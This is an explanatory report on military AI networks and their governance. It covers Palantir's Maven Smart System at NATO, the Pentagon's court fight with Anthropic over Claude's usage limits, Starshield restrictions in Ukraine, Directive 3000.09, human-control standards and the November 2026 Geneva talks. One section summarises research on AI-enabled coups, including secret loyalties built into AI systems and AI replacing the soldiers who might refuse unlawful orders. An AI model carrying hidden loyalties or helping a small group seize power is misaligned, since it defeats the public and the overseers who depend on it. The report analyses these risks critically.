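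NATO bought a version of MSS in March 2025 after a procurement that took only six months, and declared it fully technically capable in June 2026. The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026) notes that one outlet reported a price of €480 million and another said the price was undisclosed. The first outlet may have confused the price with the value of the American contract, which was $480 million. Poland is also buying MSS, and Defence24's *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence. MoD signs an agreement with Palantir* reports that the Polish forces will keep full control of the data. Germany and France have so far declined to adopt MSS for their own armed forces because they worry about depending on an American supplier.

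### Why the company that joins the parts is hard to replace

Suppose a platform joins ten components. Engineers have to rewrite one connection if the buyer replaces the vehicle detector, but all ten if the buyer replaces the platform. Central Command has 179 data sources, so a new platform there would need at least 179 new connections before it could show its users what they already see.

The buyer would also need a new ontology (the list of things the system can represent) and would have to retrain tens of thousands of people. Units that have built their own tools on the platform would have to rebuild them. Each of these tasks grows as more people use the system, so the supplier becomes harder to replace even if its software does not improve.

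Palantir answers that its software is *model-agnostic*, meaning customers can run different companies' language models on it. In March 2026 its chief executive, Alex Karp, said its products were integrated with Anthropic's model and would probably work with others in future. His "probably" suggests that a choice of models was still only a plan for MSS, even if the software offered one elsewhere. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that his department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that connecting another model to classified networks took a lot of work.

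In March the Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by around the end of August. Analysts had estimated that this could take up to 18 months. In late September, ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) described the removal as still under way. Replacing one part therefore seems to have taken longer than ordered, although the lawsuits may have contributed to the delay.

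Even if Palantir's claim is entirely correct, it means that Anthropic is easier to replace, not that Palantir is. Palantir may even benefit, since model makers that compete for a place on its platform have less power to set terms.

The Pentagon has some protection against dependence on one contractor. The Marine Corps describes MSS as a government-owned platform that a contractor operates, with data and interfaces that belong to the Defense Department. Owning the interfaces should make it easier to connect a rival's product, but only if a rival has one that can do the work. The Pentagon could test this by asking a second company to rebuild one command's set-up from the government's data and timing how long it took. A state can also run such a platform itself, as Ukraine does with Delta.

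### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic supplied only the language model in MSS, yet its terms of use led to lawsuits in two federal courts. The company held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified networks. When the two sides renegotiated, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

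The Pentagon argues that a supplier should not decide which lawful missions the military can carry out, especially when the supplier can change how its product behaves. Anthropic says it applied its contract terms in good faith. According to Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company also warned that the government could punish other American companies for refusing its demands.

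On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced they would remove the company from the government's supply chain. Four days later Hegseth formally declared it a "supply chain risk", which also barred contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work. He relied on two laws, and the courts have reached different results on them.

On 27 August a federal court in California set aside the designation under the first law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that this law covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and that the court found that enforcing contract terms in good faith was neither. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, which refers to "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse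 certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive, and that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute rather than Anthropic's public statements on AI safety.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only hostile or deceptive acts because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the law. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government label any contractor a risk for enforcing lawful restrictions that officials disliked.

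Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request and argued that the Pentagon had announced its decision before finding reasons for it, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

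If the ruling stands, it could affect far more than language models. National Law Review points out that the government could call a software company a risk because it can cut off customers who don't pay or send out updates. Palantir would presumably qualify too. But the Pentagon can more easily exclude a model maker, since OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have all agreed to supply their technology for classified networks, while excluding Palantir would disrupt the platform itself. The government therefore has more leverage in practice over a model maker than over Palantir, even if the law gives it the same power over both.

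Neither side has clearly won. Anthropic lost the business, but its valuation reportedly passed $900 billion after the exclusion, so it did not depend on the Pentagon's money. The Pentagon kept its principle that suppliers may not restrict lawful uses, but it lost the only model it had integrated into MSS. The former officials also noted that the Pentagon remained interested in Anthropic's newer model, Claude Mythos, for its cybersecurity abilities.

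### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. In September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report. Microsoft turned off some storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, citing terms that forbid mass surveillance of civilians. It kept other Israeli contracts, including cybersecurity work.

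The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the data and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. If so, Microsoft could refuse to take part but could not stop the surveillance, because another company sold similar storage. The case also shows why terms of use are hard to enforce. Microsoft said it had not read its customer's data, so it depended on its own business records and on journalists to learn how the unit used the service. If a military hides its work from journalists, its suppliers may not learn about it either.

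### Speed limits on Ukraine's satellite links

Ukraine's drone units have no comparable substitute for SpaceX. They use *Starshield* to steer drones up to about 200 km behind the front and to chase incoming Russian drones. Starshield is a military service with stronger encryption that runs over the company's Starlink satellites. On the night of 13 October 2026, Starshield terminals in Ukraine began losing their connection above about 160 km/h. TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026) reports that full speed returned after about ten days. The limits came back in November. According to Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*, two military sources said late that month that the limits applied only over Russian-occupied land.

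Accounts still conflict over who ordered the limits. According to *What is going on with SpaceX's Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine?*, Reuters cited American and Western officials in reporting that the order came from inside the White House, while the Wall Street Journal's sources said that Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, gave it himself. Musk said that the US government decides on any limits to Starshield, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the decision was up to Musk and SpaceX. Cybernews' *Here's how Starlink disruptions harmed Ukraine's defenses* (2026) quotes a post in which Musk accused Ukraine of violating Starlink's terms by using it for lethal strikes and wrote that "that loophole was closed last week".

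President Zelensky said in November that SpaceX had denied any restrictions and blamed a technical problem (Cook, 2026, *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*). An accidental fault would be unlikely to start at a round speed and follow the front line. But some pilots reached 200 km/h and others lost their connection at low speeds, so the pattern is less consistent than a simple speed cap would produce.

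The restrictions weakened air defence less than some statements implied. Zelensky said that Russia's jet-powered drones were hitting electrical substations because of them. The Institute for the Study of War estimated that Ukraine's interception rate for such drones fell from 77 per cent to about 74 per cent during the October restrictions. On that estimate, the number getting through rose from 23 to about 26 in every hundred, an increase of about 13 per cent. Other defences, such as fighter jets, may have made up part of the difference at greater cost and risk. A small change in the rate matters more as attacks grow. Ukraine's prime minister expected up to 6,500 jet-powered drones in November, and at that scale a drop of three percentage points would let up to 195 more drones reach their targets.

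Accounts of how the limits affected the strike campaign also differ. One correspondent cited by TechRadar wrote that they had shut it down "at the flip of a switch". A pilot quoted in Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's report, described a gradual loss of efficiency. Slower drones are easier to shoot down, so his unit needed more of them for each target. His account fits better with TechRadar's report that Ukraine later launched even more drones despite the limit.

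Ukraine has alternatives to Starlink, but none covers all its needs. Cellular links work only in some areas and are easier to jam. Drones can relay radio signals, but this takes expensive equipment and delays the video. An Israeli satellite service works even over Russia, but requires specialists on each mission. European satellite networks are far smaller than Starlink. Many Ukrainian drones are also set up for SpaceX's equipment, and units often have to send them back to the factory to have it changed.

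The Pentagon also depends on SpaceX and has had its own dispute with the company over price. During the war with Iran, SpaceX argued that some users who paid roughly $5,000 per terminal for Starlink should have bought the Starshield service at five times that amount. SpaceX could press for this partly because it had few serious rivals, even though its customer was the world's largest military.

### Kill switches and data centres

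The October limits quickly affected Palantir, though it had no part in them. *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system* (Gray, 2026) reports that the company assured Europeans, in an interview with Reuters, that MSS has no "kill switch". Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's UK and European business, said that neither the company nor the US government could turn the system off, and that customers could run it without Palantir's help.

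This may well be true, and it would be an important difference from Starshield. Software running on computers that NATO controls can keep working after a dispute begins, whereas a satellite link can fail within seconds. But the assurance comes from the seller, and without updates the software would over time stop working with new sensors or have unfixed security holes. NATO could test the claim by disconnecting a copy from Palantir for several months and recording what stopped working.

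Suppliers of computing also risk enemy attacks on their buildings. The Iranian strikes on commercial data centres in the Gulf, which Stanley described to Congress, are good evidence that such buildings are exposed in a regional war. His testimony did not establish that the Pentagon's targeting work ran there or why Iran hit them, so the strikes are weaker evidence that companies become targets because they serve a military. Researchers would need Iranian records of how Iran chose its targets, and the cloud companies' lists of who used the buildings, to settle that question.

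The risk also extends to customers with no connection to the war. A bank or hospital may keep its records in the same building as military data, and neither the institution nor the people it serves would necessarily know. A state that moves its military data abroad, as Ukraine did, makes the data safer from nearby missiles but depends on the host country and the company that runs the servers.

### Whether rivalry drives adoption

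Many officials believe that great powers adopt military AI because their rivals do. *Mutually automated destruction* (2026), a New York Times report carried by the Indian Express, gives an example. In September 2025 China paraded drones that could fly autonomously alongside fighter jets. Pentagon officials concluded that the American programme was behind and pressed companies to speed up. In March 2026 Anduril began making a similar drone in Ohio, three months ahead of schedule.

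This is fair evidence that rivalry affects the pace. But a factory that opens six months after a parade must have been planned before it, so the parade cannot explain why the programme existed. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, says that the three powers are building AI weapons as a deterrent, and his company profits if governments agree with him.

Maven began because of a backlog of drone video. General Jack Shanahan, who helped set it up, recalled that "we had a problem we could not solve without AI". Ukraine adopted drones because Russia had invaded and Ukraine was short of soldiers and shells. These needs would have existed without a race between the United States and China.

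Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who ran the automation-bias experiments, rejects the idea of an arms race. He compares AI to electricity, a general technology that armies adopt because it is useful for nearly everything. The comparison works well for ammunition records but less well for armed drones, which have few other uses and whose value depends on what the enemy has. Budgets would be better evidence. If rivalry were the main cause, spending should rise more after a competitor's advance than after an improvement in the technology. China's military AI budget is secret, so outsiders can't make this comparison for the country that matters most to the argument.

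### Whether smaller states gain

Cheap drones and software might also narrow the gap between large and small states. The Pentagon's first order in one recent programme was for 30,000 attack drones at roughly $5,000 each, a total of about $150 million, which many medium-sized countries could afford. According to The Indian Express, the wide availability of AI now allows states such as Turkey and Pakistan to develop new capabilities.

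Ukraine, the strongest case, has pinned down Russia's Black Sea fleet with remote-controlled boats and held off a much larger army with an improvised arsenal. Ukrainian sources told TechRadar's correspondent that medium-range drones had cut road deliveries of Russian fuel by 60 per cent over the summer. The figure comes from one side in the war, but even half that reduction would be large for weapons of this price.

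Large states can buy the same drones in greater numbers, which may limit the advantage to small states. The Pentagon wants more than 200,000 by 2027, and Russia has copied many of Ukraine's methods. Coordination also depends on satellites and computing that few states can build themselves. Ukraine wrote its own targeting software and makes many of its own drones, yet a foreign company or government could slow its operations by limiting a satellite service. Small states therefore seem to gain most from cheap coordination at short range, where they can use radio or cable, and less at long range, where they need someone else's satellites.

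### Whether fewer people means a weaker check on rulers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that if AI systems and robots could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group might be able to seize or keep power illegally without the cooperation of many other people. Rulers who attempt this have always needed such cooperation, especially from soldiers, and people can refuse to give it. In August 1991, for example, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. The paper also warns that someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems, and proposes that AI should obey the law and refuse to help with a coup.

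Having fewer people work on an unlawful operation could make it less likely that anyone refuses or reports it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each person has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others. Somebody among 2,000 people would almost certainly refuse or report it, but the chance falls to about 18 per cent with 20 people, the size of the targeting cell in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. A system that needs fewer officers also has fewer potential witnesses, and much of what the public knows about Lavender comes from six officers who talked to a journalist.

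The calculation exaggerates the difference in some ways. People under one commander face the same pressures, so their choices are not independent, and most of the 2,000 would see too little of the operation to know it was unlawful. Large staffs have often carried out terrible orders. Soldiers also stage most coups, so an army with fewer soldiers might have fewer plotters.

The argument also depends on technology that no army has yet fielded at scale. A targeting cell of 20 people still needs pilots, mechanics and crews to load missiles, all of whom could stop work. Ukraine's robots and drone swarms also need crews. Cutting staff in one office therefore weakens the check only slightly. It would weaken much more if armies also replaced pilots, guards and maintenance crews with machines, because a ruler would then need few people for the whole operation.

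Suppliers could partly replace the people who leave. Anthropic refused to remove two limits and Microsoft cut off some services, much as an officer might refuse an order. But voters did not choose these companies, and their interests may differ from the public's. A supplier whose software runs a large part of an army could also misuse that position. The appeals court's ruling would discourage such refusals, since the government could exclude any company that built restrictions into its product. Henderson's dissent would give companies more room to refuse but also make the military more dependent on their judgement.

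## Laws, directives and negotiations on human control

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon argued that the law, not a supplier, should limit how the military uses AI. The law of war binds people and states, while newer rules on autonomy deal with weapons. Software that helps to choose a target is neither a person nor, under most definitions, a weapon, so much of a networked system is not directly covered by either set of rules.

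### What the law of war requires

Anyone who plans or approves an attack has three main duties. Under *distinction*, they may attack only fighters and military objects. Under *proportionality*, they must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Under *precaution*, they must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. These duties are set out most fully in a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but the core of these duties still binds them as *customary law*, which arises from the settled practice of states.

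In the truck case, distinction depends on whether the truck carries a launcher. Proportionality depends on who is asleep in the house by the road and the military value of destroying the launcher. Precaution may require a new image if the last one is ten minutes old and a drone is close enough to take another.

Software can supply facts for all three judgements, but the duties stay with the people who plan and approve the attack and with the state they serve. That state's obligations are the same whatever tools it uses to detect targets. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) makes the same point about autonomous weapons, which existing law already covers. That law is difficult to apply because a person who activates such a weapon may not know what it will hit, or when and where, so she has to judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be proportionate.

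The word "feasible" makes the duty of precaution flexible. A force with live video of the whole road can check more than one with a paper map, so better sensors should raise the standard. An officer with ten seconds to decide can't do much checking, but this excuses her side only if the enemy set the pace. If her own commander chose to approve hundreds of strikes a day against targets that were not about to move, more checking was feasible and the commander decided against it.

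### Directive 3000.09

The main American rules on autonomy are in Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued it in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. One of its stated purposes is to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks (Department of Defense, *DoDD 3000.09*, 2023).

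The directive distinguishes autonomous weapons, which need no operator once activated, from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets an operator has selected. Designers of both kinds must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when and how to use force. The weapons must also perform reliably under realistic conditions, and the people who authorise or operate them must follow the law of war, according to a Department of Defense press release.

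None of this is a ban or a requirement for a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which examined the 2012 version, notes that the phrase appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy at the time. American officials treat "appropriate" as a flexible standard, so a crew defending a ship from missiles may need to decide in seconds, while the planner of an attack on a factory can take days. This flexibility is sensible, but it makes a breach hard to prove because the directive sets no minimum.

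Under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it. Exemptions include some operator-supervised defences against incoming missiles, and the Pentagon can waive the review when a military need is urgent. Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the 2023 version, told Breaking Defense that the directive does not cover early research and field experiments, or prohibit any particular weapon. In December 2025 Congress made reporting waivers a legal requirement, in a section of the annual defence act titled *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*.

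Outsiders can't judge how strict the reviews are. Human Rights Watch reports that in January 2023 a Pentagon official would not tell civil-society groups whether any weapon had ever gone through one.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered another update of the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a draft dated 3 November, still use the 2023 definition as the department's own.

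The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. This definition suits software that manages spare parts better than software that orders strikes, because a strike cannot be undone. According to NDTV, the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not provide them.

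### How a network stays outside the definition

Suppose a detector on an unarmed drone finds the truck and labels it a launcher. A ranking tool compares the weapons within reach and recommends a small guided drone. The officer sees the label, the recommendation and a button. The truck will reach a wood in ten seconds, and she has other recommendations waiting. She presses the button, and the guided drone destroys the truck.

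The scope section of the U.S. Department of Defense directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. The table shows how the rules apply to each part and, for comparison, to an armed drone that searches the road by itself.

| Part | Status under the 2023 directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Detector on an unarmed drone | Outside it | No |
| Ranking tool | Outside it, if it counts as separate software | No |
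| Guided drone that attacks the truck the officer approved | Covered as semi-autonomous | No |
| Armed drone that searches the road and attacks any launcher | Covered as autonomous | Yes, twice, unless exempt or waived |

In both arrangements, software finds the truck, classifies it as a launcher and directs a weapon at it. The only difference is that in one of them an officer has to press a button. This difference is large if she has time to look at the picture and some reason to doubt the label, and small if she has neither. Even then, only the armed search drone has to go through the two reviews.

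The guided drone must allow appropriate human judgement, so a lawyer could argue that ten seconds is too little time. But the drone's makers can reply that it will wait indefinitely for approval. The time pressure comes from the truck's movement and the number of other recommendations, neither of which is part of the drone's design.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close the gap by widening the definition of a weapon system to include the AI-enabled kill chain itself, including the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets. Reviews would then cover the detector and the ranking tool as well as the drone. This would be an improvement because reviewers could measure how often the whole chain selects the wrong target.

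Widening the definition may not be enough. If the whole chain counted as one weapon, the officer would be its operator and pressing her button would count as intervening, so the chain would be semi-autonomous and would still not need senior review. To require that review, the rule would also have to cover the quality of the approval. It could, for example, require a review whenever software proposes a specific target and the approver normally has less than a minute. Commanders might then allow 61 seconds to avoid the review, but approvers would still have six times as long as the officer had.

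A wide definition can also cover too much. Lundgren and Wood point out that if everything contributing to an attack forms one system, even an individual soldier could count as an autonomous weapon. A weather forecast also affects the choice of weapon, but there is little reason for a deputy secretary to review it. A workable definition might separate software that singles out a particular target from software that only provides general information.

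Some current reforms make it easier to clear parts of a system separately. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up defences against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish their reviews of such weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need, and systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive legal review. If one service has cleared a component for a certain use, others must use its paperwork to speed up their own approvals. This avoids repeated work, and commanders facing drone attacks have good reason to want it. But a sensor that is harmless when it alerts a guard may be dangerous when it sends data to a gun. The memorandum allows a new safety review after a material change that creates new risk, so whether such a sensor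 is reviewed again may depend on whether officials count the new connection as a material change.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions may offer a better route, because it requires its parties to review new "means or methods of warfare" as well as new weapons. A network that changes how an army finds and approves its targets is arguably a new method, even if every part of it is old. The drafters did not have software in mind, and states disagree about how far the duty reaches, but any government could adopt this reading without waiting for a new treaty.

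### Softer rules for software that is not a weapon

The Pentagon's six responsible-AI tenets, set out in a 2021 memo, still cover much of the software outside the directive. They call for testing, oversight and monitoring in use. Alissa Czyz, who directed a Government Accountability Office review of how developers follow the tenets, told KJZZ that the memo is not a department instruction (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

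Her team surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets and support tactical decisions. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, but four said their project's requirements were not aligned with them, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few for a reliable percentage, and some were at an early stage. The staffing shortfall is more worrying, because the Pentagon authorised its responsible-AI division to hire ten people in 2023, and only three of the posts were filled in February 2026, with little prospect of more.

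Congress may turn part of this into law. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Senate's draft defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment" and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. The bill uses the directive's vague phrase without defining it, but applies it to planning as well as to weapons. It would therefore cover the ranking tool in the truck case, which makes it more relevant to networks than most proposals with stricter wording.

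### Human control and human command

The best-known international proposal is *meaningful human control*. Its supporters generally mean that a person should understand what a system will do, have enough information to judge each attack and be able to stop it. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that 42 states, not including Australia, called for this standard in a joint statement in September 2025. British policy documents use both "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human oversight", while NATO's principles refer to appropriate judgement and clear human responsibility.

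Oversight and meaningful control overlap but do not mean the same thing. A supervisor who watches a screen and can press "stop" has oversight, but she has meaningful control only if she would notice when to press it. Applied strictly, a standard of meaningful control would count the officer's ten seconds as a failure, whichever part of the network caused the hurry. It therefore suits networks better than any definition of a weapon does. However, each government would decide for itself what was meaningful, and could meet the standard on paper by adding a stop button.

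Hepworth and colleagues object to the word "control" because, in their view, it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage every movement. They prefer *meaningful human command*, drawing on Australian doctrine, in which a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, makes decisions, and leads. Control is narrower and concerns how others carry out the work. A commander in the truck case might state the aim of stopping rocket attacks on a town, set an area, forbid attacks within 300 metres of any house, and order everything to stop at dawn. She would then watch the results instead of approving each strike.

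This lets people exercise judgement when they have time for it. It also describes a swarm more accurately, since nobody can follow every drone. But it relies on the machines staying within the commander's limits, and a limit of 300 metres from any house does not protect a house that is missing from the map. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, answering "Yes and No" on whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command. A military could therefore use the language of command to justify removing human approvals before its machines were good enough to operate without them.

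The United Nations expert group on these weapons has moved to a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". More states can accept it, partly because "context-appropriate" leaves them free to disagree later about what it means.

### Definitions for a purpose, and limits that others can check

Lundgren and Wood think the search for one correct definition of autonomous weapons is a mistake. They argue that the usual definition covers far too much, including landmines and missile interceptors that have existed for decades. Very demanding definitions cover too little. A 2017 British document said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons, which was an easy claim to make because it described autonomous systems as able to understand "higher-level intent and direction". Hepworth and colleagues similarly criticize China for backing a ban in 2018 but defining the banned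 weapons by implausible criteria.

Lundgren and Wood instead propose a neutral base definition, to which users add terms for a particular purpose. A test engineer might add whether the system learns after deployment, and a treaty negotiator might add whether it attacks people or only objects. The same approach could produce a category for networks in which software proposes the target and a person approves it. Lundgren and Wood deliberately take no position on what should be legal, so their framework would help negotiators write a rule but not agree on one. Flexible terms could also let a government choose the definition that exempts its own equipment.

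Rules for decision-support systems need not define what counts as a weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, holds that such software should support human judgement, not replace it. In practice, users would need the time and the means to check a recommendation against other information. Of the proposals, this one most directly addresses the officer's problem. However, some software influences decisions without recommending anything. Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a system that combines sensor data into a shared picture for commanders. If that picture shows a tractor as a launcher, the officer may attack it even though no program advised her to.

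Another approach limits what a weapon may attack, where and for how long. For example, if a civilian vehicle uses a road every ten minutes on average, a drone allowed to search there for half an hour will meet about three, while a drone allowed five minutes has at most about a 50% chance of meeting one. An inspector with the flight record can check whether the drone kept to its area and time limits, which is much easier than deciding whether someone's judgement was meaningful.

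The ICRC also wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots takes a similar position. These bans would stop the kind of test reported from Chasiv Yar. But a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would probably not have covered Israel's reported use of Lavender, because officers approved the targets, even if they spent only 20 seconds on each. Area and time limits have the same gap. The officer in the truck case could approve every strike separately, inside a small area and within five minutes, and still be wrong about all of them. Good rules would therefore need to set physical limits on weapons that search alone and standards for how people check the targets software finds before approving them.

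### The Geneva talks of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. The treaty's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November.

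Before the UN talks began, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua lists Ukraine among the states that supported or would accept a new protocol, even though Ukraine is fighting a war in which autonomy could help it.

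Supporters of a treaty argue that the general duties in existing law leave too much room for interpretation and that technology is moving faster than diplomacy. A clear ban would also give armies, courts and manufacturers the same rule to follow. Those who favor existing law argue that distinction, proportionality and precaution already apply to every weapon, that a treaty could forbid systems that turn out to spare civilians, and that careful states would obey it while others cheated. The objection about cheating applies to most arms treaties. The argument that existing law already applies is stronger for weapons than for networks, since the general duties give little guidance on how much time or information the person giving approval must have.

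The conference gave the expert group two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying the way to a binding text was "still open". UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one by the end of 2026. Russian objections to procedure led to the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), and the conference never carried out its planned review of how states apply the existing convention.

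States have agreed to work on a text instead of only discussing the subject, but any of them can still block it in 2028. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty.

Support is wider in the UN General Assembly, because it decides by majority. In October 2026, 163 states in its First Committee, which handles disarmament, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The full Assembly usually votes on the committee's texts in December. The 163 votes are not directly comparable with the 100 or so at Geneva, because the Assembly has 193 members, its disarmament resolutions don't bind them, and a state can support "an instrument" without wanting a binding one.

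Some observers and former military officials want governments to prepare talks outside the convention, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom. States negotiated the 1997 landmine treaty and the 2008 cluster bomb treaty this way. Both treaties made the weapons less acceptable, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. If those three also stayed out of a treaty on autonomy, it would leave out some of the main developers but still bind many countries that might buy their weapons.

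A binding treaty might also miss most networked systems. In 2026 the expert group agreed on a definition, quoted by Lundgren and Wood, of systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by their operator. In the truck case, the detector identifies the target, the officer approves it and the drone engages it, so the definition would not cover the chain. Negotiators could fix this with a separate rule on software that proposes targets, but they have already had difficulty agreeing on rules for weapons.

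### Who is responsible when the work is divided

Suppose the truck was carrying vegetables. In 2019 an analyst had marked the farm it came from as a rocket depot, and nobody had updated the entry. A company's detector gave the truck a high score, partly because of that entry. The commander had ordered his staff to clear every recommendation quickly, and the officer approved this one in ten seconds.

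The state is the easiest party to hold legally responsible, because it answers for the conduct of its armed forces as a whole, so nobody has to show which person made the decisive mistake. Getting a state to accept responsibility is harder, since international courts usually need its consent to hear a case. In 1996 the United States settled Iran's case over the airliner that USS Vincennes had shot down, and agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal responsibility.

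Criminal guilt is personal, and most war crimes require intent or knowledge. Some courts also accept recklessness, when a person knows of a serious risk and goes ahead. An honest mistake is generally not a crime, so it matters that the UN mission on Iran described the failure at Minab as more than negligence. In the truck case, the analyst forgot an update, the officer trusted her screen and the developer may never have heard of the farm, so probably none of them would be guilty.

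The doctrine of *command responsibility* makes commanders liable for crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. It doesn't help much here, because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. A program can't commit one, and several small mistakes by different people don't amount to one. The commander could still be guilty for his own conduct, for example if he knew the records were unreliable and ordered his staff to skip the checks. Military discipline covers more than the criminal law on war crimes, since an army can punish simple neglect of duty.

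The company is the hardest to hold legally responsible. Its contract may make the customer responsible for the data, as Palantir said of Maven. In a 1988 case about a helicopter, the US Supreme Court also protected military suppliers from many lawsuits over design faults if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the product matched them and the supplier had disclosed the dangers it knew of. This protection may apply less well to software, because a company that issues updates every few weeks can't easily show that the government approved each change in detail.

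The accountability section of the 2026 presidential memorandum covers free speech, unlawful surveillance and privacy, but does not divide responsibility for a wrong strike. A fair division would hold each person responsible for what they could control. The owner of a record would be responsible for keeping it current, the developer for disclosing known error rates, the commander for the pace and the required checks, and the officer for what she could see and had time to consider. Assigning these duties before a war would also show which duties nobody has, such as giving the warning that Central Command staff expected from Maven.

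Investigators could apply such a division only if the system recorded who entered each fact, when someone last checked it, what the officer's screen displayed and how long she looked at it. The Army's early NGC2 prototype kept no log of what its users did. Someone outside the chain of command also has to receive the log, because otherwise the people who set the pace will judge whether it was to blame.
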